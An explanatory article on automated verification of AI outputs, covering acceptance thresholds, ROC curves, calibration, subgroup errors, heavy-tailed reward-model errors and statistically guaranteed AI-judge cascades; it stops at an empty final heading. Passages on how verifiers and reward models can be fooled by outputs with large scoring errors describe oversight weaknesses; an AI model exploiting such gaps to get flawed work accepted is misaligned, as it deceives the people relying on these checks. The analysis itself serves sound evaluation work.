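# Stricter acceptance thresholds and better verifiers in automated evaluation of AI outputs

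## How an automatic verifier accepts or withholds an AI output

Automated evaluation is the use of software to judge an AI model's output, such as an answer, a mathematical proof or a change to a program. The software may run tests, apply a trained scoring model or have a second AI model assess the output. Often, an output that scores high enough goes to a user or into a codebase without anyone reading it first. Some of these outputs will be wrong. An operator who finds that too many are wrong can raise the required score and withhold whatever falls below it, or build a verifier that better distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones.

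Software development shows why people have handed this decision to automatic verifiers. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The remaining human review also became thinner, with written comments on about 21% of pull requests instead of 39%. Developers did not revert changes more often than before, but reverts only reflect defects that somebody noticed.

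According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular public repositories had no recorded review. Of those with a recorded review, 59% were reviewed only by agents. Maintainers may have read some of these pull requests without commenting, so the share that no human looked at is probably lower than these figures suggest.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides whether to accept a code change. When an AI agent submits a change, RADAR first checks whether it is eligible, then compares a machine-learned risk score with a threshold, then has a language model read the code. The model must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and find no sign of risk. A change that passes every stage can land without human review, and any other change goes to a person.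 RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. Engineers reverted the changes it reviewed at a third of the rate for other changes, but Meta built RADAR to pick out the safest changes, so a lower rate is expected. The revert rate also does not measure how many of the bad changes pass the checks.

A *candidate* is an AI output being considered for acceptance. A *verifier* is any automatic check that gives a candidate a score or a pass/fail verdict. The *acceptance threshold* is the lowest score at which the system accepts a candidate without further checking.

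### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifiers apply fixed rules, such as comparing a final answer with a known one. They need little compute but can reject correct answers. For example, V, Rathee and Anand (2025) note in *Trust but Verify!* that a rule may not recognize "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as the same answer. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they miss any bug that those inputs don't trigger. *Aletheia* (2026), a paper on training verifiers for code, describes runnable programs with accompanying tests as scarce even in competitive-programming data, and automatically generated tests as prone to gaps.

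Developers train a reward model, usually on labelled examples, to output a score. An outcome reward model scores only the final answer, while a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. An AI judge is a language model that writes an assessment of the candidate and then gives a verdict or a grade. It can work in almost any domain, though V and colleagues note that an off-the-shelf model in this role often does worse on reasoning benchmarks than one with specific training. A formal proof checker, by contrast, accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of a logic, so the main remaining question is whether the formal statement matches what people meant.

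Outside formal proof, verifiers routinely accept outputs with errors. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions insecure code that passes static checks and flawed reasoning that reaches the correct number.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a coding model writes 1,000 patches, of which 600 are correct and 400 are wrong, and suppose that someone has established by hand which are which. Verifier A gives each patch a score. At a lenient threshold the outcome is this:

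| | Accepted | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong patches | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| All patches | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* (π) is the share of candidates that are correct before any checking, here 0.60. The *true acceptance rate* (T) is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, here 540 of 600, or 0.90. The *false acceptance rate* (F) is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, here 80 of 400, or 0.20. Much of the literature calls T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate.

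The people who use the accepted patches care about *precision* rather than either of these numbers. Precision is the share of accepted patches that are correct, which here is 540 of 620, or 87.1%. The remaining 12.9% is the *accepted-error rate*, also known as selective risk. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that the automatic system decides by itself, which here is the share it accepts, 62%.

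F and the accepted-error rate are easy to mix up, since both count the same 80 wrong patches. F divides them by all the wrong patches and the accepted-error rate divides them by all the accepted ones. Dorner and colleagues give the relation between the quantities:

coverage = πT + (1 − π)F

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

The second formula is easier to read as odds. Among accepted candidates, the ratio of correct to wrong is π/(1 − π) multiplied by T/F. For verifier A that is 1.5 × 4.5, or 6.75 correct patches for every wrong one. The verifier affects this ratio only through T/F, while π/(1 − π) depends on the model that wrote the patches. If the same verifier checked patches from a weaker coding model that gets only 300 in 1,000 right, it would accept 270 correct and 140 wrong ones, for a precision of 65.9%, assuming T and F stay the same. They may not, because a different model makes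 different mistakes. A verifier's precision therefore means little without the base rate.

### The ROC curve

T = 0.90 and F = 0.20 describe verifier A at one threshold. Its *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection) shows both rates at every threshold, with F along the bottom of a square and T up the side. When the threshold is above every score, the verifier accepts nothing, so both rates are zero and the curve starts in the bottom-left corner. As the threshold falls, the verifier accepts the patches one at a time, highest score first. Each correct patch moves the curve up by 1/600 of the square's height, and each wrong patch moves it right by 1/400 of the width. The curve reaches the top-right corner when the verifier has accepted every patch. Verifier A's curve passes through the point where F = 0.20 and T = 0.90.

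A perfect verifier would score every correct candidate above every wrong one, so its curve would run straight up the left side and then along the top. Scores unrelated to correctness would, on average, give the diagonal. The height of the curve above the diagonal reflects the verifier's *discrimination*, which is how well its scores rank correct candidates above wrong ones. Discrimination is usually summarized by the area under the curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The area averages over the whole curve, including thresholds no operator would choose, so it can hide a weakness at the thresholds an operator might use.

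A verifier that returns only "pass" or "fail" has one operating point besides accepting every output and accepting none. An operator who finds a test suite too lenient can adjust a threshold only if the suite also reports a graded score, such as the fraction of tests passed. Otherwise, the operator has to write more or better tests.

### Ranking and calibration

*Calibration* concerns the values of the scores, while discrimination concerns only their order. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level t, its predictions at that level are correct with probability t. If a verifier is perfectly calibrated, 90% of the patches it scores at 0.9 are correct.

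A verifier can be calibrated without ranking patches well, and it can rank them well without being calibrated. If a verifier gave all 1,000 patches a score of 0.6, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 60% of them are correct, but it would be useless for choosing among them. If every score from a calibrated verifier with a good ranking were halved, the order and the ROC curve would stay the same, but the scores would no longer be calibrated, since 90% of the patches with a score of 0.45 would be correct.

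A verifier's threshold implies a particular error rate only if its scores are calibrated. If they are, accepting outputs that score 0.9 or above keeps the expected error rate among accepted outputs at 10% or less. Similarly, the "8 out of 10" in RADAR can't be read as an 80% chance that the code is safe without data to support that reading.

### Accepting a candidate and trusting a verdict

Research on withholding uses the same words for two different decisions. In the patch example, only a "pass" has a direct effect, because it releases the patch, so the error that counts is accepting a wrong patch. Scoring below the threshold does not mean a patch is judged wrong, and 60 of the 380 withheld patches, about one in six, are correct.

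In other work, the system decides whether to trust an AI judge's verdict, which may be wrong whether the judge picks the first of two answers or the second. If the judge's confidence is too low, the system declines to decide the case (*abstention*) and may pass it to a stronger judge or a person (*deferral*). *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes a method of this kind that selects which AI judge to trust on each case. Its guarantee covers agreement with human raters, which is not quite the same as correctness.

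The two views give different figures for the same verifier. If we read "withheld" as a verdict of "wrong", A decides all 1,000 cases and errs on 140 of them, passing 80 wrong patches and failing 60 correct ones. Its error rate is then 14% at full coverage, compared with 12.9% at 62% coverage when only acceptance counts. A stricter acceptance threshold removes the lowest-scoring outputs from the accepted group, while a stricter standard for trusting verdicts removes the unsure cases in the middle and keeps the confident ones at both ends. Anyone applying a result from one setting to the other has to check which errors were counted.

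The theory of when to accept or withhold an output goes back to the reject option in statistics. C. K. Chow studied it for character recognition in 1957 and returned to it in 1970. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits the 1970 paper with the cost-based model of when to abstain. Chow assumed the underlying probabilities were known. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), El-Yaniv and Wiener studied what a system can achieve when it must learn from a finite sample, in terms of a trade-off between risk (the average loss on the cases the system keeps) and coverage. In their example, a user demands an error rate of at most 2% and wants the largest coverage that allows it.

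### Two movements on the same picture

Verifier A accepts 620 patches, of which 80 are wrong. If that is too many, the quick remedy is a stricter threshold, which moves the operating point down and to the left along A's existing ROC curve. A then accepts fewer of the 80 wrong patches, and usually fewer of the 540 correct ones too, because the curve never rises as F falls. A still ranks the patches in the same order.

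A better verifier replaces the curve. If the new one passes above A's point or to the left of it, the operator can accept fewer wrong patches while keeping all 540 correct ones, or keep the 80 errors and accept more correct patches, or take some of each. (Improving the coding model would help as well, by raising π, but that changes the candidates and not the check.)

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports ways both to trade one kind of error for another and to reduce both in OpenAI's automated code reviewer. The reviewer looks for bugs rather than correct patches, so precision is the share of its comments that identify a real problem, and recall is the share of real problems it finds. A missed bug corresponds to a false acceptance, and a false alarm to a correct patch held back. Varying the instructions from "only the most critical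 issues" to "as many findings as possible" traded one kind of error for the other, much as changing a threshold does. Giving a GPT-5 reviewer access to the whole repository and the ability to run code helped it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. For deployment, the team deliberately gave up some recall, reasoning that developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms.

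The two movements can look alike from a single pair of numbers. If a vendor's new verifier has F = 0.10, half of A's 0.20, it is not necessarily better than A, because a stricter threshold might also lower A's F to 0.10. The buyer needs to know each verifier's T at that same F.

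## What a stricter threshold does to accuracy and coverage

Suppose the operator of verifier A raises its threshold until T = 0.50 and F = 0.05. A then accepts 300 of the 600 correct patches and 20 of the 400 wrong ones. Precision rises from 87.1% to 93.75%, and coverage falls from 62% to 32%. The stricter threshold withholds 300 more patches than the lenient one, of which 60 are wrong and 240 (four in five) are correct.

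### Why only T/F and the base rate matter

The precision formula divides correct acceptances, πT, by all acceptances, πT + (1 − π)F. Dividing both quantities by πT gives

precision = 1 / (1 + [(1 − π)/π] × [F/T])

At a given base rate, precision depends only on the ratio T/F. A verifier with T = 0.90 and F = 0.09 therefore has the same precision as one with T = 0.10 and F = 0.01, although it accepts nine times as many candidates. A stricter threshold raises precision only if it cuts F by a larger factor than T. Between A's lenient and strict settings, F falls to a quarter of its value and T to a little over half, so T/F rises from 4.5 to 10.

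On the ROC plot, T/F is the slope of a straight line from the bottom-left corner to the operating point. The slope of the curve at that point is the same ratio for the patches that a slightly higher threshold would remove. If the curve is less steep than the line, those patches are less likely to be correct than the average accepted patch, so removing them raises precision. This is true everywhere on a strictly concave curve (one that bends steadily downwards), and Dorner and colleagues prove that tightening the threshold on such a curve always helps. On a curve with a dent, tightening can lower precision.

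The formula also gives the T/F needed to reach a target precision. A precision of 99% means 99 correct patches accepted for every wrong one. With 600 correct patches in 1,000, the pool has 1.5 correct patches per wrong one, so the verifier needs a T/F of 99 / 1.5 = 66. With the weaker coding model, which gets only 300 in 1,000 right, the verifier needs a T/F of 231.

A low base rate also reduces precision in the strict setting. At a base rate of 0.05, with T and F unchanged, precision is only 34.5%. *NOVA* (2026) analyses this effect in AI systems that search for new knowledge and keep whatever passes verification. As candidates that are both valid and new become rarer, even a small false acceptance rate can make most of the newly kept items invalid.

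### The ceiling on precision

Suppose A's ROC curve is a straight line from the strict setting down to the origin. A still stricter threshold might then give T = 0.25 and F = 0.025:

| Setting | T | F | T/F | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 540 | 80 | 62% | 87.1% |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 300 | 20 | 32% | 93.75% |
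| Stricter | 0.25 | 0.025 | 10 | 150 | 10 | 16% | 93.75% |

The last step halves coverage without improving precision. An operator who needs 95% precision would need a T/F of about 12.7, which A doesn't reach at any threshold.

Dorner and colleagues derive the general limit. They study a system that samples answers to one question until the verifier accepts one, in which case the system's accuracy equals the verifier's precision on that question. Write T′(0) for the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. Very close to the origin, T is approximately T′(0) × F. Substituting this into the precision formula makes F cancel, leaving

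limit of precision = T′(0)π / (T′(0)π + (1 − π))

For A, T′(0) is 10 and the limit is 93.75%. T′(0) measures how much more common the very highest scores are among correct candidates than among wrong ones. The limit is therefore the share of candidates at the very top of the ranking that are correct, and it doesn't depend on how well the verifier orders the rest.

The formula assumes the curve is smooth near the origin and T(0) = 0. If T(0) is above zero, the verifier has a threshold at which it accepts some correct candidates and no wrong ones, so its precision there is 100%. Such a threshold can also appear by luck in a small sample. If 93.75% of A's top-scoring patches are correct, a sample of 20 of them will contain no errors about 27% of the time.

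A coarse scoring scale can produce a straight line to the origin. If A gave the same top score to all 320 patches that it accepts at the strict setting, no threshold could separate them, and the operator could shrink the group only by withholding some at random. Dorner and colleagues had to reject some top-scored answers at random in some of their experiments, because their AI judges often gave an answer full marks after only a few attempts. This used more samples and did not improve accuracy.

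*Give Up to Get More* (2026) reports T and F for several reward models at two thresholds. The problems come from MATH500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), limited to those that an 8-billion-parameter model solves less than 30% of the time. The ratios below use rounded figures, so the small ones are rough.

| Reward model and problems | T at F ≈ 0.05 | T/F | T at F ≈ 0.01 | T/F |
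|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen process reward model, MATH500 | 0.54 | 10.8 | 0.15 | 15 |
| InternLM2 reward model, MATH500 | 0.07 | 1.4 | 0.02 | 1.7 |
| ArmorRM, GPQA | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Qwen process reward model, GPQA | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 2 |

In the first row, the stricter threshold improves accuracy but greatly reduces coverage. In a simulation with an average of two attempts per problem, it cut the share of problems with a wrong accepted answer from 7.2% to 1.5%, and the share with a correct accepted answer from 12.6% to 3.5%. Accuracy among accepted answers rose from about 64% to 70%, but the system answered only a quarter as many problems. In the second row, T/F hardly changes. In the last row, T/F is below 1 at the lenient setting, so the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one, and accepting answers at random would give better precision.

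### Why lenient settings do not predict strict ones

Dorner and colleagues prove that the accuracy of accepted candidates at strict thresholds generally cannot be extrapolated from measurements at a few lenient ones, where accepted candidates are plentiful. For any accuracy observed at lenient thresholds, some ROC curve fits the observations and leads to an accuracy of 0 at the strictest thresholds, while another fits them equally well and leads to 1. Assuming a concave curve rules out the worst outcomes, but if accuracy is still rising at the last observed threshold, it could improve no further, reach 1, or end up anywhere in between.

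Another verifier could match A at both the lenient and the strict settings but give its highest scores to 180 correct patches and no wrong ones. Its curve would start at T = 0.30 on the vertical axis and still be concave. An operator who tested the two verifiers only at those settings would find no difference. At a threshold that accepts only those 180 patches, the new verifier would have a precision of 100%, while A's precision never exceeds 93.75%.

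The experiments used Qwen3 and Llama models both to write answers and to score them. The scoring model reasoned about each answer and graded it from 0 to 10, and in most runs the final score was the average of five grades. For a few questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the researchers sampled and scored 1,000 answers per question. They used these answers to estimate each verifier's ROC curve, then applied the precision formula to predict the accuracy of sampling until acceptance, and the predictions were close. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave nearly identical results at low thresholds but diverged as the threshold rose, because their ROC curves were similar at the top right but had different slopes near the origin.

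The team then had a small Qwen3 model answer the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets, with at most 25 attempts per question. A question with no accepted answer counted as wrong. On GSM8K, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed the same at lenient settings, but the larger one performed better at strict ones. The theorem covers single questions, and this result is evidence that the problem also appears across a whole test set, though it comes from only one family of verifiers.

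Someone who plans to run a verifier at F = 0.01 therefore has to test it near that value. That takes a lot of labelled data, since 400 wrong patches would yield only about four false acceptances. Choosing a threshold from such data with a statistical guarantee is a separate problem.

### Chow's rule

The ROC curve describes the available trade-offs, and an operator needs costs to choose among them. Let c be the cost of accepting a wrong patch and d the cost of a review, and assume that the reviewer always reaches the right verdict. If a patch has probability p of being correct, accepting it costs (1 − p)c on average, and reviewing it costs d. Accepting is at least as cheap when (1 − p)c ≤ d, which rearranges to

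accept when p ≥ 1 − d/c

Under the rule from Chow's 1970 paper, restated for acceptance, the operator should accept a patch only if its chance of being wrong is no greater than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the operator should accept only patches with at least a 95% chance of being correct. If a review costs at least as much as an error, the operator should accept every patch.

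The rule applies to each patch separately, and it is easy to apply it to the average of the accepted group by mistake. For example, suppose an error costs four times as much as a review, so that the rule calls for p of at least 0.75. Both of A's first two settings have an average above that. What matters is that the 300 patches between them are 80% correct, so the operator should accept them too. The total costs confirm this:

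| Setting | Total cost | Cheapest of the four when |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80c + 380d | c is below 5d |
| Strict | 20c + 680d | c is between 5d and 16d |
| Stricter | 10c + 840d | never (ties at 16d) |
| Accept nothing | 1,000d | c is above 16d |

If accepting a bad patch is worse than doing 16 reviews, even the patches A scores highest are not reliable enough to accept without review, so raising the threshold within A's range cannot help. The operator should then review every patch or find a better verifier.

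Often nobody can quantify how bad an error is. The operator can instead set a maximum error rate and seek the largest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and seek the lowest error rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that the best policy for either goal has the same form as when the harm of an error is known. The system accepts cases whose expected loss is below a cutoff, possibly choosing at random among cases exactly at the cutoff, and only the cutoff's value depends on the goal.

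Chow's rule needs p, and a verifier's score may be a poor estimate of it. An error in the estimate matters only if it moves a case across the cutoff. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when the cutoff is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes the rule as inappropriate for inexact scores estimated from data, and notes that the rule then no longer agrees with a cutoff chosen from the ROC curve. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of data and reports better results on remote-sensing images.

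### Confident errors in a subgroup

A single threshold can improve the accepted set as a whole while making one part of it worse. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patches change a database and that A tends to give high scores to wrong patches of this kind. The totals in this table are the same as before:

| | Lenient: correct / wrong accepted | Precision | Strict: correct / wrong accepted | Precision |
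|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 database patches | 32 / 24 | 57.1% | 10 / 15 | 40.0% |
| 900 other patches | 508 / 56 | 90.1% | 290 / 5 | 98.3% |
| All patches | 540 / 80 | 87.1% | 300 / 20 | 93.75% |

Overall precision rises by almost seven points, but precision on database patches falls by 17 points. These patches now account for 15 of the 20 remaining errors.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in image and text classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. It uses five datasets in which classifiers tend to rely on a misleading cue. For example, chest X-rays of patients with fluid around the lung often show a chest drain, a common treatment. A classifier can learn to look for the drain and then miss untreated patients, the ones a doctor most needs to find.

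Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more. The results for the group with the lowest initial accuracy were much less encouraging:

- On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour in photographs and gender is the misleading cue, accuracy for the worst group fell as the confidence threshold rose.
- On the chest X-rays, a set of bird photographs and a set of online comments, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. According to a summary by Stanford AI Lab, it never gained more than 10 points until so few cases remained that the estimates became noisy.
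- On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as average coverage fell to 50%. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

To explain these results, Jones and colleagues define a prediction's *margin* as its confidence if it is correct and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. Raising the threshold removes predictions with margins near zero, and accuracy is the share of the remaining predictions with positive margins. Their proof covers margin distributions that are symmetric and left-log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution is concave up to the mean, as it is for normal distributions. Under these conditions, raising the threshold never lowers a group's accuracy if its accuracy without abstention is at least 50%, and never raises it if that accuracy is below 50%.

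For example, suppose 90% of cases have normally distributed margins with mean 1 and the other 10% have mean −0.5, both with standard deviation 1. With no abstention, accuracy is 84% in the large group and 31% in the small one. A confidence threshold of 2 raises accuracy to 99% in the large group but lowers it to about 9% in the small one. Overall accuracy rises from 79% to 95%, so anyone who checked only the average would miss the decline in the small group.

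The theorem doesn't cover the worst groups in the bird photographs and X-rays, because their margins are skewed. Accuracy for these groups starts above 50%, but it rises and then falls as the threshold increases. Even when a higher threshold helps every group, it often helps the strong ones more. Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that kept the same numbers of correct and wrong predictions but chose them without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group.

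Their most successful remedy was to train the classifier to minimize its loss on whichever group it handled worst. This brought the groups' initial accuracies closer together, and abstention then consistently improved accuracy on the worst group. The method requires group labels during training, which developers often don't have.

These experiments concern trust in a verdict rather than acceptance, so their percentages don't carry over to accepted patches, though the same failure can occur there, as the database example shows. More direct evidence shows that verifiers' errors are uneven. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a verifier that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. Rule-based answer checkers accepted on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics,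 but only 35% to 58% in general science. Coverage from verifiers like these comes disproportionately from easy problems and familiar fields, and a single figure for the whole pool would hide this.

### Scores with heavy-tailed errors

A higher threshold can also fail without any identifiable subgroup if a verifier occasionally makes a very large scoring error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as U = V + X, where V is the candidate's true quality and X is the scoring error. They examine how the average V among candidates with U above a threshold t changes as t grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

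The effect of a stricter threshold on average quality depends on the tail of the error X, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. X is *heavy-tailed* if large errors thin out more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues prove that if X and V are independent, X is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average quality of the accepted candidates approaches the average quality of all candidates as the threshold rises. This happens because the highest scores go to candidates with huge errors in their favour, and those errors are unrelated to quality. If large errors instead thin out faster than any exponential curve and V has no upper bound, the average quality of the accepted candidates grows without limit.

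The effect on patches is easy to work out by setting V = 1 for a correct patch and V = 0 for a wrong one. A correct patch passes when its error exceeds t − 1 and a wrong patch passes when its error exceeds t, so T/F is the ratio of those two probabilities. The table compares normally distributed errors with errors from a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, at the base rate of 0.60:

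| Threshold t | T/F, normal errors | Precision | T/F, heavy-tailed errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 91.3% | 2.8 | 80.8% |
| 4 | 43 | 98.5% | 2.1 | 75.5% |
| 10 | about 15,000 | above 99.9% | 1.4 | 67.1% |

The ceiling on precision depends on the tail of the scoring errors. With normal errors, precision approaches 100% as the threshold rises. With heavy-tailed errors, it peaks early and then falls back towards 60%, the precision of accepting every patch. An exponential tail is an intermediate case in which T/F is constant at high thresholds, producing the same straight line to the origin as in verifier A.

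Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, then used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores on the Llama text looked approximately normal. On random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. An automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly found only modest scores. These results are mildly reassuring, but the tests measured total scores rather than errors, and no search can cover every possible sequence.

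The weakest assumption in the analysis is that scoring errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate it. People choose a scoring method because it works on ordinary outputs, and it may stop working on unusual ones. An AI judge might assess plain answers well and still give top marks to a long, confident answer with a subtle flaw. Such errors depend on the answer, so treating them as random noise understates the risk. Under independence, accepted candidates can't be worse on average than the whole pool, so "catastrophic" here means only that selection brings no improvement. When errors depend on quality, selection can produce a set that is worse than the original pool.

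Weaker assumptions that sound sufficient may not be. In one counterexample from the paper, V is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The scoring error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, and the verifier measures the best candidates perfectly. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling candidates with large errors, because these are far more common than candidates of extreme quality. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the accepted set approaches 1, because candidates at the top of the middling range need the smallest errors to pass. (The paper incorrectly gives this limit as 0.) With independent errors of variance 4, the average would grow without limit, because the best candidates could also be overestimated.

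### Verifiers that only pass or fail

None of this gives an operator a threshold to raise when the verifier returns only a pass or a fail. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse such verifiers through T, F and the difference between them, called Youden's index. For a system that samples until the first pass, with no limit on how selective it may be, their formula for the shortfall from perfect accuracy is

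shortfall = (1 − π) × (1 − π(T − F) / (πT + (1 − π)F))

This simplifies to the accepted-error rate. The index alone is a poor guide to precision, since it falls from 0.70 to 0.45 between A's lenient and strict settings even though precision rises.

Pass/fail verifiers can differ widely in accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500 a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an AI judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The judge's T/F, the share of correct answers it accepts divided by the share of wrong answers it accepts, is about 2.5. Withholding half of its passes at random would halve both T and F and leave precision unchanged. Rerunning a deterministic test suite would return the same verdicts, so raising its T/F would require a different verifier.

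## Choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee

The error rates given so far for verifier A are exact because someone checked all 1,000 patches by hand. An operator normally has to choose a threshold from a smaller labelled sample, the *calibration set*, and then apply it to unchecked patches. Suppose the operator will tolerate an accepted-error rate of 10% and labels 50 patches to test A's lenient setting. A accepts about 31 of them. The true error rate at this setting is 12.9%, so the operator should reject it. But in about 42% of such samples, three or fewer of the accepted patches are wrong. Three errors in 31 is 9.7%, so the setting would appear to meet the 10% limit.

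Trying many thresholds on the same sample makes this worse. An operator who picks the most lenient threshold with an observed error rate below 10% will tend to pick one where the sample happened to contain few errors. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) describes a possible case at a company that uses a panel of AI judges to predict which version of a web page won a real customer trial. In the data used to develop the method, Cohen's kappa between the panel's unanimous calls and the outcomes was about 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On 33 unanimous calls from held-out trials, kappa was −0.10. Dooskin calls the second result inconclusive because 33 calls are too few to show that the earlier signal was false.

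### Testing thresholds from the strictest down

The method in *Trust or Escalate* accounts for both problems. Its judges compare two answers, and a verdict counts as an error if it disagrees with the majority of human raters. The same arithmetic applies to accepted patches. The user sets α, the highest tolerable error rate among the verdicts the system keeps, and δ, the highest tolerable chance that the calibration set leads to a threshold whose error rate exceeds α.

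For each threshold, the user counts the n verdicts in the calibration set that the system would keep and the k of them that are wrong, then computes an upper bound on the true error rate:

upper bound = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Here Bin(n, R) is the number of errors in n independent cases that each have a probability R of being wrong. The bound is the highest error rate at which a sample with so few errors would still turn up with probability δ. For verifier A and δ = 0.1, it works out as follows:

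| Sample | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 patches, lenient setting | 31 | 3 | 9.7% | 20% |
| 1,000 patches, lenient setting | 620 | 80 | 12.9% | 14.8% |
| 1,000 patches, strict setting | 320 | 20 | 6.25% | 8.4% |

With a limit of 10%, only the strict setting passes.

To choose a threshold, the user starts with the strictest and works down, stops at the first one whose bound exceeds α, and uses the last one that passed. The starting threshold has to keep at least 22 labelled cases, because with fewer the bound exceeds 10% even if every verdict is right. Testing many thresholds in this order is safe because the user can end up with a bad one only if the first bad threshold in the sequence passes, and the probability of that is at most δ. The usual alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds, so with 40 thresholds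 each would have to pass at 0.0025 instead of 0.1.

The method extends to a cascade of judges, ordered from cheapest to strongest. The cascade accepts a judge's verdict if its confidence meets that judge's threshold, and otherwise sends the case to the next judge. Cases that don't meet the last judge's threshold remain undecided. The user calibrates each judge only on the cases that reach it, with δ divided by the number of judges. The chance that any judge has an error rate above α is then at most δ. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so it stays within α if each of them does. With three judges and δ = 0.1, each needs at least 33 labelled cases instead of 22. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives the same kind of binomial guarantee for a system that sends uncertain cases to a second mode of judging.

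The main experiment used TL;DR, a set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers set a target of 90% agreement with human raters and δ = 0.1. They calibrated on 500 comparisons and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits. The cascade started with Mistral-7B, followed by GPT-3.5-turbo and then GPT-4-turbo.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
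| GPT-4-turbo, every verdict kept | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold set by the observed error rate alone | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the statistical test | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Setting the threshold by the observed error rate missed the target in more than half of the runs. The cascade covered almost as many cases and met the target about as often as δ = 0.1 requires, and its two cheaper judges decided more than half of the cases it covered. In a separate test on chatbot answers, agreement between human raters averaged 82% on the cases the cascade left undecided and 90% on those it decided, which suggests that the undecided cases were more subjective.

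These judges are now several generations old, so the coverage figures are weak evidence about current models. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, tried the method with newer open models on a harder task, picking the best of 5 to 20 answers instead of 2. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, 82% of runs met the target with 5 answers and 50% with 20, short of the guaranteed 90%. They attribute this to the confidence scores, because higher confidence no longer reliably went with fewer errors when there were many answers to choose from.

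That explanation is incomplete. The argument about the first bad threshold doesn't require the error rate to rise steadily as the threshold falls, so a poor ordering should reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee. Each run measured success on a test set no larger than the calibration set, so noise may explain some of the shortfall, but it probably doesn't explain a success rate of 50%. Their remedy did work in their tests. The system first narrows the answers to a shortlist that very probably contains the one humans prefer, then picks from the shortlist or abstains. More than 90% of runs met the target, and with GPT-OSS-120B choosing among 10 answers, coverage rose from 50–58% to 64–72%, depending on the dataset.

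### Leaving room for one more case

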